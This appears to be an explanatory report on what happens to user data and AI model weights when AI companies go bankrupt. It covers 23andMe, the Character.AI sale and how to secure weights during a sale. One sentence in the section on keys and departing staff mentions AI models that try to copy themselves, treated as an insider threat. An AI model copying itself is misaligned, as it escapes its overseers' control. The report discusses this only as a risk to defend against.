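Cases about customer data show how much a company's published promise can affect a bankruptcy sale when a statute supports it. In the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, state attorneys general have also asked the court to exclude certain AI models from the sale.

### Toysmart and the privacy ombudsman

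Toysmart, an online toy shop that Disney mostly owned, told its customers it would never share their personal information. After it closed in 2000, it advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued it for deception, then agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only as part of its whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would follow the same privacy policy.

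Dozens of states objected that this still broke the promise, and the bankruptcy judge declined to set conditions before anyone had made an offer. A Disney subsidiary then paid the estate $50,000, and Toysmart destroyed the list. This kept the promise and gave the creditors some money, but it worked because the list was cheap. Someone who wanted a failed lab to delete a model worth $1 billion would have to offer the creditors about $1 billion.

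Congress responded in 2005 by adding the rule on personal information to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. The rule applies if a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy is in effect when the bankruptcy begins. The office-holder may then sell the information in only two situations:

- The sale is consistent with the policy.
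- A consumer privacy ombudsman has joined the case, and the court approves the sale after considering the circumstances and finding that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

The United States Trustee appoints the ombudsman, an independent person, at least seven days before the hearing. Under section 332, the ombudsman can speak at the hearing and advise the judge on the privacy policy, what consumers could gain or lose, and alternatives that would protect them better. The estate pays the ombudsman's fees. The ombudsman cannot block a sale, choose the buyer or supervise the buyer afterward.

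A company can avoid the requirement altogether if its privacy policy reserves the right to transfer data when it sells the business.

### 23andMe

The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, with about 13 million customers. Hackers had obtained personal data on about 7 million of them in 2023, and the resulting legal claims were perhaps its heaviest financial burden. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records the bidding:

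- In May, seven bidders took part in an auction that opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million.
- The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up to buy the business. After the auction, TTAM offered $305 million.
- The court allowed a final round in June. Regeneron did not raise its bid, so TTAM won.

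Texas, California, and a group of 29 states and Washington, D.C. challenged the sale on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe’s Proposed Bankruptcy Sale Prompts States’ Challenge* (2025). They relied mainly on state laws that require DNA-testing companies to get a customer's separate consent before transferring genetic data. Many states dropped their opposition before the hearing ended, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas, and Utah did not.

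23andMe argued that section 363(b)(1) exempted it from these laws, because its privacy policy allowed it to sell data along with the business. Judge Brian Walsh disagreed. He held that a commercial company in bankruptcy must generally obey state laws on what it may sell. He pointed out that a trustee could otherwise ignore the laws on selling firearms, endangered species or human organs.

By the same reasoning, a state law against selling certain model weights would bind a lab's office-holder. Judge Walsh's ruling does not bind other judges, but it draws on earlier appeals court decisions, including one from the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware.

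He read section 959(b), which requires trustees to manage and operate property lawfully, more narrowly and thought it did not govern a sale of the business. A state that wants to control who buys a model may therefore need a law about transferring models, not just one about operating them.

Judge Walsh agreed with the states that their laws applied, but he ruled against them. 23andMe planned to move its business and data into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that moving data within the corporate group to keep the business going did not require customers' consent, and that the state laws did not cover a change in who owned the company.

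If he had blocked this plan, 23andMe could have issued new shares to TTAM under a Chapter 11 plan, and the data would have stayed with 23andMe. The company estimated that this would cost at least $20 million more.

A lab could use either method to get round a law that restricted only transfers of weights. It could put the weights in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's shares. The law would be harder to avoid if it also covered changes of control, as Britain's National Security and Investment Act does.

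The ombudsman in the case was Neil Richards, a law professor. He could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy promises, or that it complied with state law. He recommended several safeguards:

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Get each customer's express consent before transferring their data | Judge Walsh refused, because the sale would change little for customers and TTAM might withdraw |
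| Or let TTAM hold the data but not use it until the customer consents | He refused for the same reasons |
| At the least, notify customers and tell them they can delete their data | 23andMe and TTAM agreed to do this |
| Forbid TTAM to use data against customers' best interests | He refused, because nobody had the job of interpreting or enforcing such a duty |
| Set rules for deleting dead customers' data | He praised the idea but left it to TTAM |

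A judge would face the same enforcement problem with a general duty to "use the model safely". A specific condition that a named regulator could enforce, such as a ban on publishing the weights, would be easier to impose.

TTAM voluntarily agreed to adopt 23andMe's privacy policy, permanently keep customers' rights to delete their data and withdraw from research, and not share personal information with insurers. It also agreed to obey privacy laws from which it might be exempt as a non-profit, and planned an independent privacy board. These commitments helped persuade Judge Walsh to approve the sale on 27 June 2025, though he accepted that no court could ensure the data would stay protected after the sale closed.

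The buyer's identity also mattered, because Wojcicki had run 23andMe for years and TTAM planned to keep the same staff, security practices and policies. Customers who distrusted her could delete their accounts, as about 1.9 million had done since the bankruptcy filing. People worried about a lab's weights have no similar way to protect themselves.

Forty-one states and Washington, D.C. filed claims of nearly $100 billion over 23andMe's 2023 data breach. *Settlement Approval Sought To Resolve Government Entities’ 23andMe Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company's bankruptcy trust has proposed to settle them for $18 million, or about two cents for every $100 claimed. Even if the claims were inflated, a regulator is likely to achieve more by getting conditions attached to a sale than by claiming damages afterwards.

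### Character.AI goes up for sale

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and share them with each other. In 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology and rehired the founders. Character.AI said it would make more use of models trained by others.

The company then faced a series of claims that its chatbots had harmed children. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the parties settled in October 2026. Kentucky sued in January 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first case of its kind by a state. By then the company had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

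Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon is hearing the case, *In re Character Technologies* (No. 26-11603).

The company signed an agreement with Disney the next day. For $20 million, Disney would get certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Disney was a "stalking horse", a first bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The company later found a second stalking horse for the rest of its assets:

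| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC |
|---|---|---|
| What it would get | A non-exclusive licence and certain legal claims | The app, brand, AI models and user accounts |
| Opening bid | $20 million | $10 million in cash, plus certain liabilities |
| Fee if another bidder won | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| Bid after the auction | $20 million | More than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |

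Disney's licence is non-exclusive, so the company could still sell the same technology to Smirks and Pangs. If the licence includes any model weights, both buyers will hold copies.

### The states' nine conditions

On 14 October, 39 states and Washington, D.C. notified the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The notice reserved their right to object later but was not itself an objection (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. They also wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026).

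The first dispute was about the auction rules. On 23 October, 32 states objected that the rules required any rival to Disney to bid at least $21.7 million, even though any bid of $15.2 million or more would leave the estate better off (Rijo, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*, 2026). The gap may reflect money Disney had already paid, since its deal included a prepayment agreement. Judge Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on 4 November.

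The next day, the company published a template contract for buyers of everything outside Disney's licence. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page contract included none of the attorneys general's nine conditions. The contract transferred the assets "as is" and excluded state investigations from its definition of a "material adverse effect", its test for serious problems with the company. Any protection for users would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

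### The contract of 16 November

On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs, a buyer that had existed for one day, as its lead bidder. The purchase would include the AI models, the app and users' chats, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

The two companies signed their contract on 16 November. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes new assurances that Character.AI gave the buyer about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. These assurances expire when the sale closes, and users could probably not have enforced them anyway because they were made only to the buyer. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after closing.

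The contract also requires a court order that does all of the following:

- allows the chats and account data to move without further consent from anyone
- finds that the buyer is not liable for users' interactions with the app before closing
- imposes no obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted.

A private contract cannot bind a judge, but if Judge Shannon adds a condition that the buyer dislikes, the buyer may be able to walk away, and the creditors could lose the sale. Judge Walsh cited a similar risk as one reason for not requiring customers' consent in 23andMe. A buyer of frontier model weights could use the same kind of clause to resist a ban on publishing them. The judge would then have to choose between imposing the ban and getting creditors the highest price.

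On 19 November, Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal its investment strategy (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). Character.AI later identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

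An anonymous backer would be a bigger problem in a sale of dangerous weights. Without knowing who controlled the buyer, a court could not assess the buyer's security or its reasons for wanting the model, and officials could not tell whether the deal needed foreign-investment review.

### The request to exclude models

The United States Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November. The sale hearing was then due to start on 3 December, which gave her 15 days. In the 23andMe case, Richards reported about six weeks after the court ordered his appointment.

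Two days later, the states objected to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general joined the coalition and that there are more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors.

The Character AI user data in the planned auction included IP addresses, location information, and risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The buyer would have no duty to delete data when users asked, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

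The states made three main legal arguments:

- **The company's promise.** Its privacy policy said "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Whether that prevents this sale may depend on whether the policy also reserved a right to transfer data with the business, as 23andMe's did.
- **State privacy law.** The states argued that it bars the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those that users created as minors.
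- **Laws on companion chatbots.** The states argued that the company cannot transfer the platform without the safeguards these laws require.

They asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations, other sensitive data, and the models trained on such data, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

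Deleting a conversation from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and people can sometimes extract them. Jones adds that even if nobody could recover the conversations, the company would still benefit commercially from having used them. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

Excluding only some models would require reliable records of each model's training data. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the buyer that it had kept records of where that data came from. The records might show that some models used no improperly collected data. But Kentucky alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model. If those disclosures influenced every current model, the buyer would need a replacement, such as an openly published model,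 to run the app.

A model excluded from a sale would remain in the estate, and the company would have to guard it, delete it or find another buyer.

### Orders to destroy models

The states cited two cases in which the FTC did obtain the destruction of models.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the data covered by the order and any models or algorithms it developed with that data.

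WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In 2022, the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any models or algorithms they had built with information from children under 13.

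These orders stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have used. They are useful precedents for the states, but both came from settlements with companies that were not bankrupt, and no creditors argued that the models were needed to pay their claims.

The bankruptcy of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is a closer parallel. The FTC alleged that the company's face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. In December 2023, while in Chapter 11, Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The order needed the bankruptcy court's approval. A regulator can therefore get a model deleted during a bankruptcy, but Rite Aid's creditors had little reason to resist, because a pharmacy chain can operate without face recognition. Character.AI's creditors would probably lose much more if its models were deleted.

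It is also uncertain whether a bankruptcy judge could order models destroyed at the states' request. Judge Shannon could more easily refuse to approve the models' sale and leave regulators to seek their destruction separately, which the automatic stay would not normally prevent. But a destruction order against Character.AI might not cover copies that other companies hold under licence.

All three destruction orders depended on how a company had obtained or used personal data. They provide no basis for destroying a dangerous model that a lab trained lawfully, but the same reasoning could require destroying a harmless model if the lab misused personal data to train it.

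### The auction and the company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the 1 December auction. The next day, Character.AI described the winning bid as "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is almost two and a half times Smirks and Pangs' opening cash bid. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

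Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform, and that user information was moving with it so that people could still access their accounts and chats. It also said the deal excluded under-18 users' accounts and data. In November, the states had described those accounts as part of the sale, so the exclusion looks like a concession, although the company did not say when the buyer agreed to it.

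Some precedent supports treating the sale of a running business differently. The FTC's proposed settlement with Toysmart would have allowed a sale of the customer list together with the website, and Judge Walsh stressed that 23andMe would continue much as before. But in both cases the buyer would have had to follow the existing privacy policy. The contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contained no such requirement.

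Character.AI now says the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. This is another voluntary promise unless the final contract or the court's order makes it binding. Leaving children's accounts out of the sale does not settle what should happen to any model trained on their chats. If the company identifies children by the age they registered with, it will miss those who gave a false age.

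The court moved the sale hearing to 7 and 8 December 2026. As of 5 December, Judge Shannon had not decided whether to approve either sale or whether to exclude any models. Character.AI expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

A backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, gives the judge more room to impose conditions. If Smirks and Pangs refused a condition that Immersive would accept, the creditors would lose only the difference between the two bids. For example, if Immersive's bid were worth $30 million, losing a $32 million bid would cost them $2 million.

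The states may not be able to reverse an approved sale. In 23andMe, Judge Walsh noted that it was unclear whether they had a right to appeal. Section 363(m) also generally protects a good-faith buyer if the sale closes before anyone obtains a stay. Sale orders normally take effect after 14 days, but judges can shorten this, and Judge Walsh reduced it to ten days. If a court waived the delay for a sale of model weights, the buyer could download them the same day.

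### What the case means for dangerous models

In the dispute over Character.AI's models, the states have focused on what chatbots said to children, what the company did with their conversations and what a buyer might do next. They have not argued that the weights would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The case may therefore establish whether a court will exclude a model from a sale because of its training data, but probably not whether it will do so because of the model's abilities.

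The states' argument about companion chatbots illustrates how a safety law can apply to a buyer. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers whoever operates such a service for users in the state. Smirks and Pangs would therefore have to comply with it after buying the app, regardless of its contract terms. However, a buyer that had never trained a frontier model would have no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53, even if it bought a far more capable model.

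A sale of dangerous weights might also attract fewer objectors. State attorneys general could object to the sale of Character.AI because they had privacy and consumer-protection laws to enforce and millions of residents whose data was at stake. They would have much weaker grounds under those laws if a lab sold an unreleased model without any customer data. Federal officials might intervene if the buyer was foreign. If the buyer was American, the judge might hear only from the lab, the buyer and the creditors, who could all want the sale to go ahead.

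A judge reviewing the sale of a model would have no equivalent of the privacy ombudsman to consult. The Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information as details that individuals gave a company to get a product or service, mainly for personal or household use. Text that a lab copied from public websites does not fit that definition, and neither do most of a model's weights.

If the lab was selling its users' private chats along with the model, an ombudsman might still investigate whether the model could repeat them. But section 332 does not require an ombudsman to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon or whether the buyer could protect the weights from theft.

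## How can the weights be kept secure while the company is being sold?

The office-holder has to guard the weights until the sale closes. That may take weeks or months, while the lab is short of money and its engineers are looking for other jobs.

Theft can happen soon after a company files for bankruptcy. Thieves took more than $400 million of cryptocurrency from the exchange FTX within about a day of its filing in November 2022. FTX's new managers could see that the coins were gone, but a lab might not notice that someone had copied its weights, because it would still have its own files.

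### Who pays for security

Section 503(b) of the Bankruptcy Code counts the necessary costs of preserving the estate as administrative expenses. Security staff's wages, storage bills and a security firm's fees incurred after the filing should all qualify, because a leak could destroy most of a model's value. For work done before the filing, employees have priority for up to $17,150 each in recent unpaid wages, while a security firm is an ordinary creditor.

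This priority is worth little if the estate has no cash. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.AI was still losing a lot of money when it filed. A company in that position usually needs a rescue loan, or permission to spend cash that is already a lender's collateral. Either way, the lender will want to approve a budget and can refuse to fund outside security tests or a night shift of guards. The loan agreement may also treat overspending as a default.

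The rescue loan often ranks ahead of administration expenses too. If the case switches to Chapter 7, the new trustee's costs are paid before any unpaid bills from Chapter 11. Security contractors who know this will ask for payment in advance.

The cash budget can also determine the timetable. According to Petition's *New Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Filing* (2026), when the battery recycler Ascend Elements went bankrupt in April 2026, it needed an emergency hearing on the sale process six days after the first hearing because of its budget. The company wanted a judge to consider the sale itself a month later. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* allowed 50 days between the filing and the auction.

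Suppose guarding a model during the sale costs $5 million, and a leak would wipe out its $1 billion sale price. The creditors gain from this spending if it reduces the chance of a leak by more than half a percentage point. If the model would sell for only $10 million, the spending has to reduce the chance by more than 50 percentage points, which is rarely realistic.

### Unpaid cloud bills

If the lab doesn't pay for new cloud service during the automatic stay, the provider can ask the court to order payment, set a deadline for the lab to keep or reject the contract, or lift the stay so it can close the account. Closing the account without the court's permission would be risky, because the lab's rights under the contract usually belong to the estate.

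The lab in the earlier example owed its cloud provider $20 million. If the buyer of the weights wants to take over the cloud contract, section 365(b) requires someone to pay that debt in full. If the buyer moves the weights to its own servers instead, the office-holder can reject the contract, and the provider becomes an ordinary creditor. Moving the weights may therefore save the estate millions, but it also gives thieves another chance to copy them.

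### Security standards for weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights after interviewing security experts and staff at AI companies:

| Level | Whom the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees |
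| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An insolvent lab needs at least security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's five-level scale, because SL2 does not protect against insiders, and many of the lab's staff may be disgruntled if they are about to lose their jobs. In 2024, RAND thought SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible.

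Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun turning SL5 into detailed requirements, aiming to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026), would keep weights in isolated "enclaves" that run only approved code, and require two people to authorise any sensitive operation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the same level. Researchers are also working on hardware-based protection for weights, one of the subjects of the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

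Many of these measures depend on special buildings and chips that take years to plan, so an office-holder could not add them during a 50-day sale. The security already in place will depend on the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against insiders and cybercrime syndicates, while others had made no public security commitments.

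The quickest improvement is usually to reduce the number of copies. RAND recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, and warns that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, even if the lab guards the others well. Serving customers makes this harder. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, points out that companies often run their models on rented chips and in shared data centres in several places. An office-holder could shut down some of these deployments, but the estate would lose income.

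### Keys and departing staff

A lab normally encrypts its stored weights, so the office-holder needs the decryption keys as well as the files. At SL5, RAND would forbid any system for recovering lost keys, because a thief could use it too. That rule is sensible for a healthy company, but it could leave an insolvent lab's office-holder unable to decrypt the weights if the key-holders leave. When the founder of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, died in 2018, nobody else could open its offline wallets. The company accidentally sent another C$470,000 of bitcoin to those wallets the day after it obtained court protection from its creditors.

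A lab can reduce the risk of losing a key by splitting it among five people so that any three can use it together. Suppose each person independently has a 30% chance of leaving and becoming unreachable. The chance of losing the key is then 16%, compared with 51% if it were split between two people and required both. The risk is higher if staff leave together, as they often do when a company fails. Requiring only two of the five would reduce the risk to 3%, but two dishonest keyholders could then steal the model.

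The office-holder should cancel an engineer's access on the day they leave and replace any key or password they knew. The same applies to AI agents that no longer need access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself as an insider threat, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to guard against this, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

Departing staff still owe the company confidentiality. In England, section 235 of the Insolvency Act also requires people who worked for the company in the year before its insolvency to give the office-holder any information the office-holder reasonably needs, but they do not have to keep working for the company.

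Keeping the staff who protect the weights usually takes money, since their shares are probably worthless. An American court can approve reasonable retention bonuses for ordinary engineers. Section 503(c) is much stricter about officers, who can receive a retention bonus only if they have a genuine rival job offer and are essential to the survival of the business. A head of security who is an officer may be harder to keep than their staff. An English administrator has 14 days to decide whom to keep, and the wages of employees kept on after that rank ahead of the administrator's own fees.

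Most office-holders will need to hire someone who can tell whether the security works. Chafetz and colleagues advise bankruptcy lawyers to bring in technical experts early, mainly to check that a company's AI is genuine and that the company owns it. The same experts could list the copies of the weights and the keys. A court must approve a trustee's professional advisers, who generally must not be creditors or shareholders. This may rule out the lab's former security chief as an independent adviser, but the trustee could still employ that person to operate the systems and ask an outsider to check their work.

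### Letting bidders test a model

A bidder will want to test a model before paying hundreds of millions of dollars for it, but it does not need a copy. The office-holder can allow tests in stages:

1. Bidders sign confidentiality agreements and read the lab's own test results.
2. Serious bidders send questions to the model on the lab's servers. The lab records the questions and limits their number.
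3. If a bidder wants to see how well the model responds to retraining, an independent evaluator does the work on the lab's machines and reports the results.
4. The lab calculates a "hash" of the file it tested, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. At closing, the buyer calculates it again to confirm that it has received the same model.

The limit in the second stage matters because a rival could train its own model to imitate the answers. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues want labs to protect a sensitive model's outputs as well as its weights.

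The lab can also restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Someone could copy two terabytes of weights in 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware allowed only 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take more than 230 days. Bidders could still receive thousands of words of answers every second, so they would hardly notice the limit.

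### Sealing documents and checking bidders

Documents filed in an American bankruptcy are normally public. Under section 107(b), the court must protect trade secrets and confidential research or commercial information if a party asks it to. The lab can therefore have its model designs, security plans and detailed test results sealed. It should never file the weights themselves, even under seal, because hackers have broken into the federal courts' filing system.

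Sealing documents can also hide a danger from people who might object to the sale. If test results show that a model can help design a virus, publishing the details could help a criminal, but a state attorney general can't respond to evidence they haven't seen. The United States Trustee automatically has access to sealed documents, while other officials may need the court's permission. The lab could file a public summary of the risk and give the full results to regulators who agree to keep them confidential.

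Hiding a buyer's identity is harder to justify. Judge Shannon approved Character.AI's lead bidder only on condition that the company reveal its backer, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Bidders usually have to prove that they can pay before they join an auction. An office-holder selling a dangerous model could also ask bidders who will control it, where they will store it, how many people will have access, and whether an independent auditor has assessed their security. RAND's security levels would give auditors a common standard. At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting a lab's investors, and there is at least as much reason to vet a prospective owner of the weights.

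The office-holder's duty to creditors clearly supports checking a bidder's identity and finances, because they affect whether the sale will close. It gives less support to checking the bidder's security, unless the office-holder is selling the model to more than one buyer. In that case, a company buying the platform would offer less if a careless licensee might leak the same weights, so the office-holder has a commercial reason to check both buyers' security.

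### Copies outside the lab

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023, after Meta shared it with approved researchers. The French company Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Partners with authorized copies therefore deserve as much attention as hackers.

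Some of those partners may also be bidders. Disney signed a transition services agreement with Character.AI on 18 September 2026, 24 days before the bankruptcy filing. Such agreements can give a bidder access to a company's systems before the court approves any auction rules. An office-holder should find out what each partner has already received and cancel any access that the partner's contract does not require.

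Losing bidders that tested the model only on the lab's servers will have no copy of the weights, but they will have documents to destroy. Confidentiality agreements usually require them to destroy these documents, though many let companies keep routine backups. The office-holder should transfer the right to enforce these agreements to the buyer, because the estate will eventually close and the buyer may then be the only party with a reason to sue.

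Backup copies of the weights are easy to overlook. A backup provider may keep deleted files for weeks, and an employee may have made a private backup that does not appear in the lab's records. Leased computers may also still contain weights when the lab returns them.

### Deleting the models nobody buys

Deleting a model can be the cheapest way to make it safe, but the office-holder should get the court's permission first. Creditors may think the model has value, and it may be evidence in a lawsuit. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct an American bankruptcy case is a crime.

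If the lab encrypted every copy of the weights, destroying all the keys makes the files unreadable. This fails if someone kept a key or an unencrypted copy. If the lab did not encrypt every copy, it must overwrite or physically destroy the disks. An independent expert can witness either process and check the logs, but cannot prove that no other copy exists.

In 2018, the year after the Canadian computer retailer NCIX went bankrupt, a security researcher found its old servers for sale on Craigslist with unencrypted customer records still on them. If the servers had contained a dangerous model, the buyer could have run it without the lab's controls. The law may stop a trustee from abandoning such a model, but somebody still has to pay for guarding or deleting it.

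### Proving that the lab still has the weights

Some labs have pledged to preserve old models, and an office-holder who honours such a pledge needs a way to prove it. A 2026 proposal would use a technique called proof of retrievability:

1. The lab registers a fingerprint of the model when it archives the file.
2. A checker regularly picks random blocks of the file.
3. The lab returns a short mathematical answer that it can calculate only if it still has those blocks.

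The checker never receives the model and learns nothing about its contents from the answers. If 1% of the blocks were missing, testing 300 random blocks would have a 95% chance of detecting the loss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Storage would cost about $10,000 over 30 years, including spare copies, according to the proposal.

A lab could cheat by registering and keeping a file full of zeros, so an independent auditor would have to confirm at the start that the registered file is the real model. The proof also shows only that the lab has a copy, not that thieves lack one or that a losing bidder has deleted theirs. Once the company closes, someone else must take over the file and keep answering the checks.

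### A checklist for the office-holder

This timetable assumes a 50-day sale of a valuable model. An English administrator would follow similar steps without the American court applications.

| When | What to do | Does the duty to creditors support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Block copying and outside transfers of the weights. Cancel access for former staff and unneeded AI agents. | Yes, because a leak would destroy the price |
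| Days 1–2 | Ask the court for permission to pay security staff and storage bills, and put both in the lender's budget. | Yes |
| Days 1–5 | List every copy and key, including those with partners and backup services. Check that enough key-holders are reachable. | Yes, because the estate cannot sell a model it cannot open |
| Days 3–10 | Hire an independent security expert and offer key engineers retention pay. | Yes, if the cost is reasonable for the model's value |
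| Days 5–14 | With the court's permission, delete spare copies that nobody needs for business or as evidence. | Yes, because fewer copies are cheaper to guard |
| Days 14–24 | Get court approval for the bidding rules and for sealing technical documents. | Yes |
| Days 24–45 | Let bidders test the model on the lab's machines. Check their identity and finances. | Yes |
| Days 24–45 | Check bidders' security and what they plan to do with the weights. | Partly: mainly if some of the price is still outstanding or another buyer will have the same model |
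| Closing day | Send the encrypted weights and the keys separately. Have the buyer check the hash. | Yes, because the buyer is paying for the model it tested |
| The following weeks | Get written confirmation that losing bidders have destroyed their documents. Wipe leased computers before returning them. | Yes, if the buyer paid for secrecy; otherwise only weakly |
| Until the estate closes | Guard or delete dangerous models that nobody bought. | Usually not, unless a law requires it or someone else pays |

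## What could be arranged before a failure to keep restrictions in force?

The simplest arrangement, a contract that transfers the weights to a safety body if the lab becomes insolvent, would probably fail because English and American law both restrict deals that take property from a company when its creditors need it. Arrangements that limit what the lab owns from the beginning, or that rest on a statute, have a better chance.

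### Clauses triggered by insolvency

English lawyers call this restriction the anti-deprivation rule. In *Ex parte Jay* (1880), a builder had agreed to put up 40 houses on someone else's land, on terms that gave the landowner any building materials on the site if the builder went bankrupt. He went bankrupt without having broken the agreement, and the Court of Appeal held that the materials belonged to his trustee.

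The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011). A Lehman Brothers company had first claim on investments bought with other people's money. A clause moved those investors ahead of it if Lehman defaulted, including by filing for bankruptcy. The court unanimously upheld the clause. Lord Collins held that the anti-deprivation rule does not apply to a genuine commercial deal unless one of its main purposes is to deprive a company of property when it becomes insolvent. It also mattered that the investors had paid for the assets. Worthington (2012), in *Good Faith, Flawed Assets and the Emasculation of the UK Anti‐Deprivation Rule*, thought the decision suggested a much smaller role for the rule.

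A lab's best English precedent may be *Borland's Trustee* (1901), which the UK Supreme Court discussed with approval. A company's rules required any shareholder who went bankrupt to sell his shares to a manager at a fair value. The judge upheld the rules because they had a real business purpose and the price was no lower in a bankruptcy. A clause requiring an insolvent lab to sell its weights to a safety body at a fair price might therefore survive in England, if the safety body could afford them. A clause that gave the weights away would look much more like *Ex parte Jay*. It would protect the public by taking the creditors' most valuable asset, even though its supporters could say they didn't intend to cheat creditors.

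In the United States, good intentions do not make a clause triggered by insolvency enforceable. Section 541(c)(1) brings property into the bankruptcy estate despite any term that would take it away because of the company's insolvency, financial condition or bankruptcy (US Code, *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 541*, 2011). Section 365(e)(1) gives similar protection to contracts that the company and the other party are still performing (US Code, *Executory contracts and unexpired leases*). In 2010, a New York bankruptcy judge held that American law made the Lehman clause unenforceable.

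The Bankruptcy Code would probably override a state law that moved an insolvent lab's weights to a regulator on the day the lab filed for bankruptcy. California law ended a general partner's right to manage a partnership when the partner filed for bankruptcy, but in *LeFever Mattson*, decided in June 2026, a federal appellate panel held that the Code overrode this law. Stretto's *A General Partner's Management Rights Survive Its Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the other partners' vote to replace the bankrupt partner was also void because it breached the automatic stay. The case law on management rights is not uniform, however. The law firm Chapman and Cutler says courts that analyse the question under section 365 often let a bankrupt member of a company lose its voting rights.

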